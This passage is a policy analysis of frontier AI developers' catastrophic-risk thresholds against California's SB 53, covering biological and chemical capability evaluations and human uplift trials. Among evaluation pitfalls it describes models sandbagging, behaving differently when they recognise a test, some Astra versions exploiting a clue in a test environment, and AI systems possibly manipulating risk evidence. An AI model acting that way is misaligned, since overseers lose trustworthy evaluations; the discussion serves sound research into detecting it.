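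| **OpenAI** | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: enabling experts to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completing the production work without people | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or carrying out novel attacks from start to finish when given only a broad goal | AI self-improvement |
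| **Google DeepMind** | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower level for significant but not severe harm | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control; higher levels for accelerating and automating AI research |
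| **Microsoft** | Four grades. High: meaningful uplift for experts with new threats, or for medium-skilled people with known ones | Offensive cyber operations, in four grades | Advanced autonomy, including AI research, in four grades |

The companies define the scale of harm more narrowly or more vaguely than the statute does. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack that killed 60 people would meet SB 53's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. Anthropic says in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and that it addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. Google DeepMind refers to "severe scale" in its levels but gives no number. The difference probably matters most for chemical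 weapons, because a model might help someone kill 60 people with a chemical long before it could help anyone start a pandemic.

The weapons thresholds also cover fewer users than SB 53, which applies to expert-level help for anyone. OpenAI's High level covers help to novices, and its Critical level covers experts only when they develop something new. Neither level covers an expert who uses a model to make a known weapon. Anthropic's pair of thresholds leaves a similar gap. Microsoft's "medium" grade does cover this case, because it includes some assistance to an existing expert with a known threat.

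Small differences in wording also matter. The statute covers help in creating *or* releasing a weapon. OpenAI's High level mentions only creating one, and Anthropic's requires help both with making or obtaining the weapon and with deploying it. Google DeepMind's description of the risk is closest to the statute because it covers development, preparation "and/or" execution.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft include radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed them among research areas for which the company was still developing threat models. Anthropic leaves them out of its main policy but covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53. That framework also covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control. A regulator checking whether Anthropic has kept its legal commitments would therefore start with the compliance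 framework, although the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic calls voluntary, is better known.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Critical level, like the California statute, requires the model to work largely alone, but it covers a narrower range of targets. A model that could cause $1 billion in damage by attacking thousands of badly defended systems might meet the statute's definition without reaching Critical, though it could still qualify as High. Google DeepMind's threshold is broader than the statute's definition because it covers help for human hackers.

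The companies' thresholds match the statute least well on autonomy. None of the four companies lists murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI acting alone as a separate risk category, even though the statute names all four crimes. All four have thresholds for automated AI research, which the statute does not mention. Anthropic argues that automated research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats arrive very quickly. But a company could test for every threshold in its main framework and still learn little about whether its model can run a large extortion scheme.

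Anthropic's research threshold is unusually precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A company would find evidence of this doubling in its own records rather than in a test of one model. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is even more retrospective, because it applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Such a threshold gives little warning, because the company discovers the crossing after it has happened.

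The baselines mostly fit the statute, which does not let developers use each other's models as the comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with the best AI models of 2023, which sets a slightly higher bar. Later, when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that another company's similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public.

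This wording often leaves unclear which test result would mean a model had crossed a threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found OpenAI's thresholds mostly qualitative, with no clear mapping to particular tests or numerical cut-offs. Stelling and colleagues scored every developer below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their scores predate the 2026 rewrites, but the thresholds in the table still contain many such words.

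The EU's Code of Practice requires risk tiers to be measurable, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of more exact wording. A model reaches its illustrative cyber tier when, after proper elicitation, it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two teams could still disagree about which challenges to use, but they could identify that choice as the source of their disagreement.

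Anthropic has moved the other way. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied each capability level to specific safeguards and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The current policy calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed. This position has some merit, since a test fixed in January may be far too easy by June. But a company could publish its current test and cut-off, then revise them openly when they become outdated. SB 53 already has a procedure for such revisions, and a dated cut-off would give outsiders something to check in the meantime.

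### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A test can help rule out a dangerous capability or help confirm one, but it rarely does both well. Suppose a developer writes basic questions that anyone able to make a certain weapon could answer. A model that fails them almost certainly can't guide someone through making the weapon, but a model that passes might be able to, or might only know what is in textbooks.

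Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Say the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability. A model that has it would pass the questions 99% of the time, and a model that lacks it would pass 60% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability is

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 0.6%.

After a pass, it is

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.60) ≈ 29%.

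The failure nearly rules out the capability, while the pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 29%. A cheap test that a capable model is unlikely to fail is therefore useful only for ruling a capability out. Its false alarms do little harm as long as someone follows them up. Developers can also run such tests often. METR's example framework includes lighter tests after every doubling of effective computing power, and Google DeepMind may use light versions of its evaluations to confirm that an updated model remains below a threshold.

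Ruling in a capability requires a test that a model without it would almost never pass, such as a long trial in which novices complete a whole chain of laboratory tasks. Suppose a capable model would pass this trial only half the time, because the trial is difficult and the sample small, while an incapable one would pass 1% of the time. A pass would raise the estimated probability that the model has the capability from 20% to about 93%. A failure would lower it only to 11%, so a developer who ran just this trial and announced that the model had failed would offer weak reassurance.

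OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows both kinds of finding. On 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model did meet the threshold. For 25 days the company took precautions against a capability it had not yet established. Waiting for certainty would have been riskier, but precautions also use resources, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

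Capable models eventually pass every test that is easy to run, and a score of 99% can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Developers can write harder questions, but this helps less than it seems to. The original test worked because anyone with the dangerous capability would pass. As the questions get more obscure, a model might fail them and still be able to help an attacker, so failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

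A developer can also assume that the model has the capability and apply the safeguards. This is prudent for one model, but if a company can't rule out the capability for any of its new models, that finding won't help a regulator tell which release deserves the most attention. The expensive tests that could confirm the capability would help, but a trial lasting several months may end after a newer model has replaced the one being studied.

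The argument for safety tends to shift from what the model can do to what would stop it from causing harm. In Anthropic's policy on misaligned systems, the case for safety may rely heavily on the model's limitations while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need evidence about monitoring, access restrictions and the model's propensities. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, before it externally deploys a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

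Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may raise the threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but outsiders can't distinguish it from weakening the standard to suit the model unless the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

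### How a proxy can mislead

Many proxies measure knowledge when the scenario depends on execution. A model may score as well as specialists on written questions while people who use it still fail at the practical task, or an agent may describe a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. Testers respond by adding practical tasks, including the tedious steps where things go wrong, and by checking whether question scores predict success on them. If they don't, low scores may still help rule out the capability, provided that the task requires the knowledge tested. Testers need to check even this use, because a model with a search tool can look up facts it failed to recall in the test.

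Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a model look safer than it is. In the example above, a capable model passed the basic questions 99% of the time. If poor prompts or a tight time limit cut that to 70%, and the pass rate of incapable models stays the same, the chance that a failing model has the capability rises from 0.6% to 16%, which makes the test nearly useless for ruling the capability out.

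A score that keeps rising with effort is a sign of weak elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, then 32% with four times the computing power and 44% with sixteen times. Nothing suggests that 44% is the limit, and on this trend another fourfold increase would take the score past a threshold of 50%. Failures with trivial causes, such as refusals, badly formatted answers or running out of steps, are also signs. Testers read the failed attempts, fix what they can, use versions of the model with few safeguards and leave a margin below the threshold for what they missed.

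Developers need a safety margin because attackers may try harder than they did to elicit dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other actors could put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into its assessments. It makes an exception for AI research because it thinks no outsider is likely to work much harder at that than Google does. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison addressed elicitation.

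Test questions and answers can also leak into the training data, which lets a model reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Testers suspect a leak when a model does much better on old public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, when it can complete a question from its opening words, or when it gives the original answer to a question whose details they have changed. To guard against leaks, they keep some questions private, write fresh ones, and put distinctive strings of text in test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A leak usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which would undermine a finding that the capability is present. But if developers train a model to refuse the leaked questions, its score may fall even though it can still help with the same task when the request is worded differently.

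The hardest fault to correct is a model recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. The model might underperform on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well in a propensity test only because the situation looks artificial. Testers check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and they compare its behaviour in obviously artificial and more realistic versions of the same task. They can also train the model on a few correct answers. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had the ability already.

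To make tests harder to recognise, testers build them from records of real use and remove giveaways such as implausibly convenient evidence. They also monitor how the model behaves after release. These measures are not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and a clean result is weaker evidence when the model is more capable. Anthropic recommends in its policy that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether the systems being assessed have manipulated much of the key evidence.

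## Question sets and automated tests for weapons assistance

SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human trials are the most direct way to test for such assistance, but they are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on written questions, automated tasks and specialists' judgement. A good test would target the bottlenecks in making or releasing a weapon, compare the model's answers with those of working experts, and avoid testing for public information. Existing tests meet these criteria fairly well for laboratory work with viruses and much less well for everything else.

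### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most widely used tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, designed its 322 questions to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. They cover methods useful for both research and weapons but leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model answers correctly only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

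The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the virologists. OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.8%, according to the safety report published with it, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, scored 58%.

The all-or-nothing marking makes the experts look worse than they are. If every question had six statements and people judged each one independently, they would need to judge about 78% of the statements correctly to score 22%, because 0.78^6 is about 0.22. A score of 58% would require about 91%. On these assumptions, the models still make less than half as many mistakes as the virologists.

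Small score differences between models mean very little. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (59% to 56%) but lower on the new one (55% to 59%).

OpenAI uses three more question sets to judge whether a model can help novices create known threats. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the writers put a serious error into a published laboratory procedure, described the failed result and asked how to fix it. A set written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific covers tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, changed several steps in any that came from publications, and added realistic mistakes.

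| Test | Questions | Expert score that OpenAI uses as its cut-off | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VCT** | 322, select all true statements | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** | 108, short answer | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| **Tacit knowledge** | 60, four options each | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
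| **TroubleshootingBench** | 156, short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit-knowledge result depends on how testers treat refusals. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, ten short of the cut-off. But refusals reflect a model's safety training more than its knowledge, and attackers may find a way past that training. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound by counting refusals as correct, which raises the total to 54. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, if it refused 16.

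Leaving refusals out of the score can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of them, and the few it answered may have been easier. It is usually better to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its safety training reduced or removed. Anthropic did this for several of its weapons tests, though that version still occasionally refused.

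After the adjustment for refusals, Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as having the capability. The test it failed, ProtocolQA, is the least relevant to SB 53. Its questions are based on published procedures, so an attacker could look up the correct version, and the public-information exclusion would probably apply. TroubleshootingBench is more relevant because its procedures are not online.

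The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached similar conclusions about what models know. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that leading models scored far above PhD level on AISI's biology questions and were quickly catching up in chemistry. It also found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

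### Agents and biological design tools

Automated tasks test whether a model can carry out a longer piece of work. In two of Anthropic's tasks, the model must design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the score of 0.80 that the company considers notable.

SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives the model three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, trying to design fragments that DNA suppliers' safety screening would miss, and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did better than the median human specialist. Another SecureBio test, ABLE, has nine tasks in which the model plans a protein design and uses specialised software such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins. GPT-5.5 refused so many of these tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. But some of its refusals contained part of the solution,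 so a high refusal rate does not prove that a model gave no help.

SecureBio tested whether Astra, working as an agent, could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced usable protein designs within the time and computing limits.

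These tasks are hard to mark because nobody makes what the model designs. On Anthropic's version of the screening test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. However, the automatic marking could reject valid approaches and accept designs that would never yield a working virus, so Anthropic plans to drop the test. OpenAI is retiring a protein test partly because some interim versions of Astra found a clue in the test environment indicating that exactly one of the five candidates was correct. A model that knew this could score about 20% by guessing, compared with a cut-off of 30%.

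The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the task. Anthropic and OpenAI both use data from Dyno Therapeutics to test whether a model can predict which variants of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if the model, given no labelled examples, does better than a simple use of ESM-2, a publicly available protein model. Mythos 5.1 met this standard. OpenAI provides 5,000 labelled examples and requires a correlation of 0.600 between the predicted and actual rankings, about twice the 0.288 that ESM-2 achieves, and Astra fell short. The two set-ups are too different to show which model is better, but a reader who saw only "passed" and "failed" would probably think Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous.

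Weak elicitation is a concern here too. In an RNA design task, Anthropic compared its models with 57 human participants, who had two to three hours each. The models had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's public evidence, uses token prices and a specialist's hourly pay to estimate that the humans had two to ten times the models' resources. Mythos 5.1 still matched the best participants on some measures, and a larger budget might have raised its scores.

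### Expert red-teaming

Anthropic also asks specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

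These ratings mean different things under Anthropic's policy and under SB 53. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and the company concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not. SB 53 requires only "expert-level" help, and a rating of 3 is close to the ordinary meaning of those words. A regulator could agree that the model was below Anthropic's threshold and still reasonably count the two chemistry experts' ratings as evidence of expert-level assistance. Anthropic had already acknowledged in June that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

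The experts' comments also suggest that users who know how to question the model would benefit most. The experts found guessed doses and yields, errors of scale as large as tenfold, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. Users with this skill caught more of these errors, while others kept them in their work. A novice might therefore get less from the model than its test scores suggest.

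The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but notes that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts. If one of the three chemistry experts had been unavailable, the published assessment of the model's chemical ability could have been quite different.

Anthropic's November model, Mythos 5.2, shows a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to write research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may mainly help people write unworkable plans faster. Mowshowitz accepts that the model is below the threshold but wants to know what score would have put it above.

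### From good answers to expert-level help

The VCT is fairly strong evidence that models can give expert-quality advice on virology, especially since the human experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. It is much weaker evidence that a novice using a model could perform like an expert. The question writers have already noticed that something went wrong, described the relevant details and listed possible answers. A novice would have to notice the problem and describe the relevant details alone, then judge the advice and carry it out.

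Ho and Berg (2025) made the best-known version of this criticism in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They examined eight companies and found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached very high scores on most public sets, except the VCT, and Ho and Berg considered high scores ambiguous.

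They also found many of the other tests too poorly described to interpret. For example, Anthropic had set one threshold at five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, without stating whether scores could exceed 100%. The 2026 system cards include more detail, such as scoring scales and descriptions of the human comparison groups, but they still omit many of the questions and answers a reader would need.

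Ho and Berg's third criticism was that the tests missed physical obstacles, including access to a laboratory and "somatic" tacit knowledge, the manual skill learned by doing experiments. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help amateurs. That uncertainty justified a precaution, but it would be a poor basis for finding that the model gives expert-level help.

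One reply is that testers can measure at least part of tacit knowledge, because much of it is not physical. Experienced scientists know which step usually fails or what a strange result probably means, and they can often explain this in words. The VCT and TroubleshootingBench cover this sort of knowledge. Ho and Berg accept the point and add that virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles.

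Another reply is that manual skill is becoming less important as machines take over laboratory work. GPT-5.5's success at programming a robot in ABC-Bench gives this some support. But the test checks the code rather than a finished experiment. Someone still has to obtain the robot and the materials, load them correctly and notice when the result is wrong. Automation may therefore make equipment the obstacle instead of skill. Ho and Berg name equipment as the other physical obstacle, but note that it may be easier to overcome because many people already have access to laboratories.

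Written tests can't settle how much these physical obstacles matter. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models and for realistic tests with proper controls. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that studies of people doing biological work would be the strongest evidence, but argues that automated tests are still useful, though weaker, evidence. That seems right, particularly because developers can repeat a question set for every new model.

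### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and release

Most of the published evidence concerns biology. OpenAI places Astra at its High level for both biological and chemical risk, but every evaluation the system card lists for that category is biological. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because biological attacks could be more severe, and it uses the biology results as an indicator for chemical risk too. This approach fits OpenAI's own definition of severe harm better than it fits SB 53, which sets a much lower casualty threshold.

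Anthropic's automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 were also all biological, so the company's view of the chemical risk depends heavily on three experts who disagreed. Judging by its contents list, Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical evaluations and nine on biological ones. AISI partly makes up for the lack of chemical tests with a set of chemistry questions and a protocol-writing task.

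The weapons evaluations listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's September cards include no nuclear or radiological tests. A heading in Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 included radiological risk, but by April the corresponding heading covered only chemical and biological risks. Governments classify much of the information needed to write and mark realistic nuclear questions, so officials may have to run the tests themselves and keep the results secret. The public therefore can't tell whether a classified test had a reassuring result or never took place.

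The tests also concentrate on creating weapons, although the statute covers creation *or* release. The VCT, the troubleshooting sets and the design tasks all concern laboratory work or design. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions cover five stages of what it calls the biothreat creation process, presumably including release, but the company publishes only one total score. Anthropic's experts consider the whole process and found Mythos 5.1 very strong at logistics and operational planning, which could help with a release, but they rate each scenario as a whole, not release separately.

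This gap matters most when an attacker doesn't need to make anything. Someone with stolen chemicals or an existing radioactive source would need help only with the release, and a model could provide it while failing every laboratory question. Developers could ask specialists to rate the model's help with release separately, and publish the rating but not the advice.

### What outsiders can check

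The VCT is easier for outsiders to check than most of these tests. Its general design and human baseline are public, and several organisations have reported results. SecureBio ran its own test of Astra and got 57.8%, close to OpenAI's 55.8%, even though the two organisations handle refusals differently.

Comparisons still require care because the same name can refer to different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%, and warns against treating its result as a score on the full test. It also lists the full test as having 279 questions rather than 322. Human baselines can be unclear too. AISI's report puts biology PhD holders' average score on AISI's own questions at 40–50% in the text but 38% in a chart caption.

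Other results are harder to verify. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific have never published their tacit-knowledge questions, which guards against leaks. The public can't use the helpful-only model versions that testers rely on, so anyone repeating the work with an ordinary account would run into refusals and filters. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 without the biological filters for only about a week.

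According to the outside review, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's wider case for safety, but it is public only in redacted form. SB 53 does little to close these gaps, because it gives outside evaluators no right to see the questions, the answers or the helpful-only model.

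## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. They can show whether the model helps a beginner do the work, which written tests don't settle. Ho and Berg thought that resolving the main doubts about written tests would probably require trials of people doing physical work.

The label covers very different experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because it doesn't specify the study's design, the effect being estimated or its direction. Two careful teams can test the same model and get different results because they chose different designs or estimated different effects.

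### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, then the largest public trial of its kind, in enough detail to follow each step.

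The researchers recruited people to stand in for the attacker in their threat scenario, a beginner with nobody to ask for help. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, and 81% were undergraduates. They were paid by the hour and may have given up sooner than a committed attacker would, but half came from biological fields and probably knew more than many attackers do.

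An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group, so only luck could make one group more skilled or motivated than the other. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what caused a difference between groups. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour hacking contest in which 120 AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But each team had registered as one or the other, so the better teams may have been more likely to use AI.

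In Active Site's trial, the control group could search the web, watch YouTube and read online textbooks, but the researchers blocked AI models and AI-written search summaries. The model group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

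Participants made a virus that is common in research and isn't known to cause disease, as a proxy for a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The trial left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

Assessors who know which group a sample came from may favour one group without meaning to. To prevent this, two coordinators collected coded samples and mixed the groups' samples before anyone assessed them. But the participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which could have affected how hard they tried.

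Researchers also need to choose their main outcome in advance, because the more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, completing the three core tasks, before the work began. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared its groups on several measures and tasks, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. Active Site did lower one pass mark after the laboratory work was over, but before the analysts knew which group the change would favour.

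### What the trials have found

The two best-known early trials are now mostly of historical interest. In OpenAI's trial, biologists and students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. In RAND's trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three played the part of attackers and wrote plans, which specialists then scored. Neither trial found a significant effect, but Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the results as conclusive.

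Anthropic ran its own planning exercise before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the drafts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that the UK's AISI commissioned to measure how much AI helps less-skilled hackers.

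| Trial | Participants and time | Comparison | Result and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouton and colleagues, 2024** | 12 teams of three; seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Internet, with or without one of two models | Plans scored 3.30 out of 9 with a model and 3.52 without; p = 0.64 |
| **OpenAI, 2024** | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students; up to five hours | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant after correction |
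| **Anthropic, 2025** | Groups of 8–10; up to two days | Basic internet resources, with or without Claude Opus 4 | Plans scored 63% ± 13% with the model and 25% ± 13% without |
| **Hong and colleagues, 2026** | 153 novices; 39 four-hour laboratory sessions | Internet without AI, with or without several models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
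| **Zhang and colleagues, 2026** | 57 novices; up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Internet without AI, with or without several models | Accuracy just over 17% with models and about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| **RAND, 2026** | 157 people; September 2025 to January 2026 | Cybersecurity challenges, with or without AI | No statistically significant uplift |

Walsh's warning fits the RAND figures from 2024. Only four teams worked without a model, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect on plan scores. The trial could therefore have missed an improvement of most of a point on a nine-point scale. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. A team's skills seemed to matter more than access to a model.

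Anthropic's trial found a much larger difference, although every participant made at least one mistake that Deloitte considered critical. Zhang and colleagues also found a large effect, but their results on six of the eight task sets came from ten people without a science background. These ten alternated between working with and without models. This lets researchers compare each person's results with and without a model, but the findings depend on a few individuals.

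Active Site's trial had a null result, but there were some signs that the model helped. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step.

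*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends this kind of detailed record over a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred. This conflicts a little with choosing one decisive measure in advance, because each extra measure adds another chance of finding an effect by chance. Researchers can do both if they name the decisive measure first and treat the rest as supporting evidence. The intermediate steps may be more useful to a regulator than the decisive measure, because they show which obstacles the model removed.

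### Why written and laboratory results diverge

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain why Zhang's novices gained a lot while Active Site's gained little.

A more likely explanation is that a written task ends with an answer, so someone who copies a correct answer from a model gets full marks without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In a laboratory, people still have to act on the advice. Two-fifths of Active Site's model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

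*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used the participants' conversations and notebooks to explain Active Site's result. Its explanation differed from that of many readers, who had taken the result as evidence that the main barrier was hands-on skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested wrong items along with the right ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials, and four others had the right materials but the wrong method.

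That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, rather than 21% (12 out of 56). The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, many of the failures came before manual skill mattered, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show more uplift.

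*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Active Site's cell-growing task gives this argument some support. The researchers had expected the task to be hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half of the control group completed it. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so basic skills were not enough for the whole process.

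### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and 10% succeed with it. A developer could accurately report this as a doubling or as a rise of five percentage points:

relative uplift = 10% / 5% = 2

absolute uplift = 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.

A rise from 50% to 55% is also five points, but it is an increase of only a tenth.

Relative uplift helps estimate the chance that a model made the difference in a particular successful attack. If the model hinders nobody, a doubling of the success rate puts that chance at 50%, as in the invented trial with 200 novices, whether the rate rises from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Absolute uplift helps estimate how many more attacks would succeed. The first rise adds five successes per 100 attempts, and the second adds 40.

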